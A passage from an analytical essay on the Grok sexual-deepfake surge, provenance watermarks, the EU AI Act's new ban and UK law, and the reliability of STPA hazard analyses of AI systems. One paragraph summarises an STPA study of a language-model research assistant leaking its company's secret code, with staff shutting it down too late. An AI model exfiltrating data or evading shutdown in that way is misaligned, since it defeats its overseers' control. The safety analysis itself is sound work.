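X said it removed illegal content and suspended offending accounts, and that people who used Grok to make unlawful pictures would face consequences. These measures all come after publication. No team of moderators could keep up with two pictures a second, and by the time the person depicted sees a picture, others have seen it too. Only the actions in the table that come before the picture appears could prevent the hazard, and the same group of companies controlled all of them.

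These companies had much of what a controller needs. The pictures were public, so the companies had plenty of feedback. X imposed a general block within weeks of the surge, which suggests it could have done so at launch, although the later leaks show the block would have been incomplete. The companies could also have expected the technique, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years.

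The evidence about the companies' aim is more indirect. Vergnolle cites internal documents saying that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month. She argues that the companies removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits the companies' first response, which kept the feature for paying customers.

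Outsiders may have influenced the timing. X first limited use three days after Ofcom's letter. A Commission official claimed that X would probably have made none of its changes without the Commission's intervention, though officials have an interest in saying so. Apple also had leverage because many people reach Grok through its App Store. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such pictures, cites an NBC report of a letter saying that Apple had threatened to remove the app.

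### Marks that travel with a picture

When somebody forges an image with a downloaded model, a social network has no record of how it was made, but marks embedded in the file or attached to it can supply some of that information.

A C2PA record, also called a content credential, is a signed statement attached to the picture file. The generator's software records where the picture came from, calculates a digital fingerprint of it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a changed picture no longer matches the fingerprint. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't carry it and a website can delete it when compressing an uploaded picture.

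An invisible watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, consists of slight changes spread across the pixels. It remains in a screenshot because it is part of the picture, and it can survive some cropping and compression. Heavy editing can destroy it, and the network needs the right detector to find it.

A mark helps viewers only if several steps succeed. In an invented example, 100 forged pictures reach a network. Generators that mark their output made 60 of them, the marks survive uploading in 30 of those, and the network detects and labels 24.

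100 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 24

Viewers would see a label on 24 of the 100 forgeries. If the network detected every surviving mark, the number would rise only to 30. Forgers can also choose tools that leave no mark, so forgeries are probably less likely to be marked than generated pictures in general. If viewers get used to seeing labels, they may take the 76 unlabeled forgeries for photographs.

EU law now requires the marking step. Since 2 December 2026, companies whose generators were on the EU market before August have had to mark the output in a machine-readable way, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to do so (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Newer generators had no grace period. The Commission published draft guidelines on these duties in May, and Covington (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding.

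Conventus Law notes that, under that draft, developers who release their systems under open-source licences must still mark the output. But someone who runs the system at home can often delete the step that adds the mark, unless the developer has trained the mark into the weights. Conventus Law also notes that a platform that only distributes generated pictures is not a "deployer" under the AI Act, so the Act's duties for deployers don't apply to it.

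The draft also covers a case very like the mayor's, in which a person shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise her policies. He can't rely on the exception for purely personal use, so he would have to disclose that the picture is artificial. That duty may help with a careless satirist, but a forger would have to reveal his own forgery to comply.

Marks that identify pictures as AI-generated help least against intimate pictures. Most people who saw Grok's pictures on X knew that Grok had made them, because its own account had posted them. The pictures in which Grok undressed women harmed those women even if nobody mistook them for photographs.

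### What the EU banned in December 2026

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 to prohibit two more practices from 2 December. The new prohibitions are in points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1).

Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent, with an exception for people who have a legal right to handle such material, which can include police officers and authorised safety testers.

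Both points cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. A provider of any other system breaks the ban only if two conditions hold. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this output and correct observed or reported misuse.

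Let P mean that the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, F that it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and S that the system has adequate safeguards. The provider breaks the ban if

P or (F and not S)

For a general image generator, P is false and F is often true, so whether the ban applies depends on the safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reaches the same conclusion and adds that capability alone doesn't trigger the ban. An app sold for undressing people without their consent is unlawful whatever filters it has, because P is true. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement obscures this difference by suggesting that adequate safeguards could make any of these systems acceptable.

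S is demanding because it includes correction as well as prevention. A provider with a good filter could still break the ban by ignoring reports that users had found a way round the filter.

The law doesn't specify how good a filter has to be. The article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. The recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, are somewhat more lenient. Under Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. It gives no acceptable failure rate, so a provider that misses 1% of unsafe sexual pictures in a difficult test can't tell from the text whether it has done enough.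 William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle.

Guidance from the European Commission may settle some of this. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

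A user who deploys a system breaks the ban only if he uses it in order to make the forbidden material. A filmmaker who accidentally gets an intimate picture that resembles a real actress doesn't break the ban, even if the provider should have had better filters.

### Bikinis, bribes and other pictures outside the ban

Point (ba) covers only intimate parts and explicit sexual activity. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini, made from a photograph of her in office clothes, would usually fall outside point (ba). The surge on X began with a bikini picture. X's own restriction covers revealing clothing, so it is wider than the EU's rule in this respect. An unknown share of the 1.8 million pictures would be lawful under point (ba), although other laws might apply to them.

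The picture of the mayor taking a bribe is outside the ban too, because she is fully dressed and the ban doesn't cover false accusations.

### Is 15 minutes of training a "significant technical modification"?

For downloadable models, the original developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification." Suppose a developer publishes an image model that won't produce nude pictures of real people, and a stranger trains an add-on that makes it do so. If the add-on is a significant technical modification, those pictures don't count against the original developer. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that still work when someone uses an add-on.

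The developer could argue that training changes how the model behaves, requires special software and pictures, and produces something the developer never released. A regulator could reply that the phrase should be interpreted in terms of effort, and that training with 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a free tutorial takes little effort, while downloading a finished add-on takes even less. The article's wording leaves both readings open.

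Recital 12 makes some allowance for developers who have given up control. Under the recital, corrective measures should be reasonable for the particular system and how the provider released it, including as open source. Providers that keep control, for example through a website, could also be expected to track and report misuse. This distinction is realistic, because a developer can't track misuse of a model that people have downloaded. It also lets a developer reduce some of its later duties by publishing the weights, though the developer still has to make the system reasonably safe before release.

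If somebody offers a system intended to produce nude pictures of a particular actress without her consent, the first branch of the test applies, regardless of how much training he did. But the ban covers AI systems, and an add-on is only a file of numbers until somebody combines it with the original model and a program that runs them. The add-on's creator could claim that he had shared only a component, and the person who assembled the system at home may never have offered it to anyone.

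The Commission has also turned to companies that help users find such tools. On the first day of the ban, it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that undress people. These companies can make the apps much harder to find.

### When the platform assesses its own risks

Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. However, when a generator is built into a very large platform, the EU still addresses the platform first.

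The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it. Only the Commission supervises the models, and under the new rules its AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same group. Under Recital 32, the assessment of a system embedded in a very large platform starts with the risk assessment, safeguards and audits that the DSA requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards whether the system breaks the AI Act.

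The DSA puts this control before launch. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) explains that the Commission is examining whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying Grok features that critically affect the platform's risks. The Commission is also examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's health.

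Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread on X as a low risk, and the sections on protecting children dealt mostly with age checks. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

In hazard analysis terms, X drew the system boundary to exclude the generator. Its reports would have missed the hazard even if every judgement within that boundary was honest. The law relies on the platform to name its own systems, and a regulator may discover an omission only after something has gone wrong. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define which related systems a platform must include, so that it can't leave out an integrated service.

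### The line in British law

Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform such as X to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and to update the assessment before making a significant change. The platform must also take steps to prevent people from seeing child sexual abuse material and intimate pictures made without consent, and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from the site, or to block it in the UK.

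These duties apply to Grok's pictures on X. But when Ofcom opened its investigation, it could not examine how people created illegal pictures in the separate Grok service, because the Act did not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom had clear powers only over pictures that appeared on X, although the same generator could undress a woman in either service. The new EU ban applies to both services because it covers anyone who offers or uses the system. It is narrower in another way, because it does not cover a platform that only hosts a forbidden picture from someone else's generator.

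SpaceXAI restricted the separate service anyway, in January and again later, after discussions with Ofcom. Ofcom says it will monitor these restrictions and is still discussing with the company how the Act applies to the rest of the service.

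## How far can such an analysis be trusted?

The researchers published their analysis of the image generator in both *Beyond the ML Model* and the supplement to the PHASE guideline. Both versions cover the same three stages, with the same six losses and the same numbers of unsafe control actions. Readers can compare the two versions to check whether the details also match.

### Two versions of one analysis

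An analyst using STPA links each hazard to the losses it could cause. The links for product integration and the storyboard are identical in both versions, but the links for two of the three data processing hazards differ.

| Hazard in data processing | Linked losses in 2023 | Linked losses in the PHASE supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pairs of text and image | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation | The same |
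| Harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation | Diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| Lack of diverse representation | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |

In each changed row, one loss has replaced another, and the researchers don't explain why. Either version is defensible, since harmful training images could make a tool's output both worse and less varied. But the change looks accidental, because elsewhere in the supplement the researchers still describe weak content filtering as a cause of lost quality.

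Both documents contain other slips. In one of the supplement's tables on the artificial pancreas, both hazards read "larger dose", although the list above it has one larger and one smaller dose. The 2023 table of unsafe control actions for the storyboard has a column for a fourth hazard, but the researchers define only three. In that table they also link a video that spreads false information to a filmmaker being unable to enter his prompts, which is hard to explain. Perhaps someone removed a hazard from an earlier draft, so the columns no longer match.

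One row of the 2023 table could mislead an engineer. In it, the researchers linked a filter for non-English text that removes too much data only to low-quality training pairs. Yet their most original finding was that this kind of filter might delete the vocabulary of particular social groups, which is a problem of representation. The supplement does mention that overly aggressive filters reduce diversity, but an engineer who had only the table might check how many captions the filter removed without checking whose they were.

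The wording of the hazards also changed. In 2023 the hazard was that the system creates a training set containing harmful content, while in the supplement it is that the system is "unable to create" a training set without such content. If a safety requirement arrives late and abusive images get into the data, the hazard has occurred under the 2023 wording but not under the later wording, taken literally, because the teams could have made a clean training set but didn't.

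### Which differences change the verdict?

The changed losses matter least for controllability, because whether someone can keep harmful pictures out of a training set doesn't depend on whether those pictures threaten quality or diversity. The links between hazards and losses could still affect a controller's priorities, and therefore its aim. For example, a team that its company judges only on quality may lose interest in a hazard that is no longer linked to quality.

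The phrase "unable to create" causes more trouble because it puts part of the conclusion into the description of the hazard. An analyst is supposed to describe the dangerous state first and then ask who could prevent it. That question is already decided if the description states that the system can't avoid harmful content.

Whether an analysis labels the filters as controllers or as controlled processes can reverse its verdict. Rismani and colleagues treat the filters as controlled processes, like the image model, in their main text, but treat the filters as automated controllers in the supplement. The 2023 paper uses both labels for the prompt filter. Both can be correct, but an analyst who uses only one may reach the wrong verdict.

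Suppose the model responds to an innocent prompt with a nude picture, and the image filter recognises and withholds it. If the filter counts as a controller, it passes all five tests for a controllable hazard, at least for pictures it recognises. If it counts only as a controlled process, only the teams remain as possible controllers. The product team set up the demo weeks ago, never sees this picture and receives no feedback from the filter, so it fails the tests for feedback and timing. The hazard then seems uncontrollable, even though the filter works equally well in both cases.

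An analyst can avoid this by treating the filter both as a controller, asking whether it can stop this picture, and as a controlled process, asking whether anyone learns of its mistakes and can correct them.

A boundary around the image model alone contains no controller that can prevent the hazard, whether the model is labeled a controller or a controlled process. The label doesn't matter because the model can't prevent the hazard as a controller, and a controlled process isn't a candidate for doing so.

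### One analyst's judgement

One person carried out all the analyses of the image generator. None of the authors was a veteran safety engineer, although four had used both methods in training or in industry. The researchers warn that analysts who started from different assumptions would identify different hazards. If an analyst maps the system wrongly, the mistake carries through to every later step.

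They also note that an analyst whose employer rewards fast launches may put less time or effort into the analysis. Several of the authors worked at Google, and the lead author's part-time internship there helped to fund the study. These ties gave the team access to people who build image generators. They could also have made the company's reputation more prominent among the losses, although the study offers no way to tell.

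The same person later led the two medical analyses and wrote the PHASE guideline, so the similarity of the three cases doesn't show that another analyst would have produced the same results. She did compare the hazards she found with the literature and experts' knowledge, and her co-authors reviewed the drafts. Graduate students and workshop participants also tried the guideline, and their comments improved its wording. Those comments don't show whether two students would find the same hazards in the same product.

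Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the guideline cannot force an analyst to be thorough. They argue that it makes omissions easier to challenge, because the analyst has to list the losses first. The image case supports this. Anyone who reads its six losses can see that none is specific to people who appear in fake pictures. A committee that discussed the same product without writing a list might leave those people out, and outsiders would have no way to know.

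Another limitation is that STPA represents relationships as control and feedback, which captures little of how people persuade each other or make decisions together. The storyboard diagram shows the client giving the filmmaker requirements, but the filmmaker may have talked the client into them, or the two may have settled on a risky idea together because neither wanted to seem timid.

### Predictions that may never come true

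*Beyond the ML Model* checks its findings against published research, but acknowledges that thorough validation is hard because the failures it predicts had not occurred. The check works for familiar problems, such as filters that miss adult content. It can't confirm the findings the researchers considered new, because those had no match in the literature.

Waiting for accidents only partly tests whether the analysis was right. If a predicted hazard never appears in the news, it may have been impossible or merely rare. The provider may also have read the analysis and fixed the fault, or the harm may have happened to people who never reported it. An accident that nobody on the team had listed is more informative, because it shows that the analysis missed something.

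Even then, people have to agree on what counts as a match. The 2023 researchers had named sexual imagery made without consent as a possible harm, so one could say they predicted the sexual pictures that X users made with Grok. But they attributed the harm to poor filtering of the training data, and the product they analysed accepted only text, whereas Grok's users started from photographs. The analysis therefore matches the event in its harm but not in its cause, because it missed the upload feature and the decision to release it, which is where a controller could have acted most easily.

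An entry that names a controller, an action and the circumstances is far more useful, and far easier to prove wrong, than one as broad as "system generates an unsafe image", which matches almost any accident.

Google made a more direct comparison with real incidents, although in a different field. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot in which two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. Based on the defects they found, an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to Google. This is encouraging, but it is a company's judgement about what would have happened. It is also easier to recognise a defect's importance after it has caused an outage than to pick it out beforehand from a long list.

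### Several analysts and their lists

To reduce dependence on a single analyst, Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, perhaps chosen for their different backgrounds, could carry out PHASE separately and compare their lists. They don't report a trial of this.

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards, so it may have found about half of all the hazards there are. The estimated total is

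40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, which leaves about 10 that neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true, and blind spots the teams share make the estimate too low. If both teams consist of engineers who think only about users, neither will list harm to a person whose photograph somebody else uploads. There could be another 40 hazards of that kind, and the calculation would still give 60.

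The analysts therefore need to differ in what they are likely to overlook. Adding a second filmmaker to the storyboard analysis would probably identify more hazards about prompts and clients. Someone who has been the subject of a sexual deepfake, or who has handled complaints about them, would be more likely to object that the list of losses is incomplete.

The teams also have to decide what to do with an entry that appears on only one list. If they keep only what several analysts found, they remove the most original ideas along with the mistakes. That rule might well have removed the worry about filters and new English words. It seems better to keep every entry at first and investigate the unusual ones, especially those that are easy to test. But more evidence may not resolve disagreements about how much a loss matters, so someone with the authority to settle them has to decide and explain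 why.

### What practitioners said

In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers concluded that the two methods could give such assessments a suitable structure but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast-paced culture.

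These reactions came after very little exposure to the methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the interviews, which took place between June and August 2022. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. None of the 30 interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, and only two were engineers. They came from six companies, four of them large multinationals, and lived mostly in North America. Their answers show that the methods sounded useful to people in the field, but not that the methods find the right hazards.

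The participants' accounts of their own work are stronger evidence, because they knew it well. They described companies that reward product teams for launching products, ethical reviews that may happen only if a team opts in, and assessors who find a problem but lack the power to make anyone fix it. Some recommended fixes would take months or years. The participants also disagreed about what a risk is, as engineers tended to think about failures and sociologists about harms.

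These accounts make the late filtering requirement in the image case more plausible, but they aren't independent confirmation. The same lead author ran both studies, and the interviews came first, so what she heard in them could have influenced which faults she later looked for.

### Other uses of STPA on AI

Rismani and colleagues know of only a handful of earlier applications of STPA to AI. One they cite is *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), by Edgar Jatho, Joshua Kroll and others. Jatho and Kroll also co-wrote the interview study, so this early work came from a fairly small circle of researchers.

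Mylius applied the method to a different problem, the risk that a language model used as a research assistant inside an AI company leaks the company's secret code. He started from a scenario that other researchers had already published, so different people described the system and analysed it. He drew the system boundary around the company, excluding the internet. The unsafe control actions he lists include staff shutting the system down too late after an attempted leak and shutting it down when no leak has happened.

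All six losses he lists are the company's, such as lost intellectual property, reputation or money. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, including harm to national security. The image case has a similar gap, since its losses came from the people who make or use the tool. Two analyses of unrelated systems can't establish a pattern, but a reviewer could check whether any STPA of an AI system omits losses to outsiders.

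Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He notes that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. To find out how much such workshops miss, someone would have to give his scenario to a group of experts who don't use STPA and compare their list with his. That comparison would be fairly easy to arrange because the scenario is public.

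### Help from language models

A language model can draft a list of unsafe control actions in minutes, which could reduce the hours that STPA takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that does this kind of work and reports high accuracy on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. Agreement with an existing analysis is useful evidence that a program can follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that it would find what the original analysts missed.

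*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues for partly automating a modified STPA while people supervise the critical steps. It is a position paper with a worked example, and the savings in time and expertise are its authors' expectations. Supervision is also vulnerable to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites research on this bias. A reviewer who receives 50 sensible entries may correct their wording without asking what is missing from the list.

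The tools can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's ideas. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the tools and identifies hazards that include a request to the model that the tool never records, rules that change between two runs, and a report released with unresolved errors. Somebody could also tamper with the product description to steer the analysis. For an image generator, omitting the upload feature from the description would alone make the resulting list much more reassuring.

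Ten runs of one language model are not ten independent analyses, because they share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A model's training data may also include the 2023 study, in which case identifying the problem with new English words would only repeat that study's finding.

### A test that would settle more

Suppose twelve teams of three people each receive the same description of a real image product and have 12 hours to analyse it. Four teams use STPA with the PHASE guideline, four use FMEA and four brainstorm without a method. No team may see another's list of hazards. This would take 432 hours of work in total, which a large provider could easily manage.

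In the first round, the organisers fix the boundary and the losses. Every entry must include a controller, an action, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The teams then use the same five conditions to decide whether each hazard on a common list is controllable. In a second round, they choose their own boundaries for the same product.

The organisers could measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

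κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two published versions of the image case provide a real example. For data processing there are three hazards and six losses, so the researchers had to make 18 yes-or-no decisions. The two versions agree on 14 of them, or 78%. Each version has 11 links out of a possible 18, so the agreement expected by chance is

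(11/18)² + (7/18)² ≈ 0.52

which gives a kappa of about 0.53. Across all three stages, the versions agree on 50 of 54 decisions, and kappa is about 0.83. These are two write-ups of one analysis by the same lead author, and separate teams would probably agree less.

The teams could agree and still be wrong, so the test also needs some known answers. The provider could plant ten faults in a copy of the product and its procedures, such as a threshold left over from an older product or a report that never reaches the team responsible for it. Judges who don't know which method each team used would count how many faults each team found. This takes days instead of years, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

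The organisers would then keep the lists and compare them with everything that goes wrong over the next two years. They should tell the provider about serious hazards immediately, because it would be indefensible to withhold a warning for the sake of the experiment. If the provider confirms a fault and fixes it, the prediction counts as correct even though no accident follows.

The incident records need to include more than news reports. Participants in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said that after a launch, companies have no rigorous way to discover social and ethical risks unless users, the media or outside auditors report them. Newspapers will report a sexual deepfake of a celebrity, but an artist may just stop using a tool that doesn't work in their dialect. Without a survey of such users, the test would penalise teams that predicted the less visible harms. Any language model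 in the test should have been trained before the incidents happened, so that its training data can't include them.

After each incident, investigators could also check the team's judgment about controllability, because a team might list the right incident and still be wrong about who could have stopped it. If the team had written that the provider could prevent the hazard, investigators would ask which of the five conditions the provider had met.

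Comparing the two rounds would be especially useful for an open-ended tool. If the teams mostly agreed on controllability under the fixed boundary but disagreed once they chose their own boundaries, the choice of boundary would be the main source of the disagreement. If they disagreed just as much under the fixed boundary, the five conditions would need clearer definitions before anyone relied on the verdicts.
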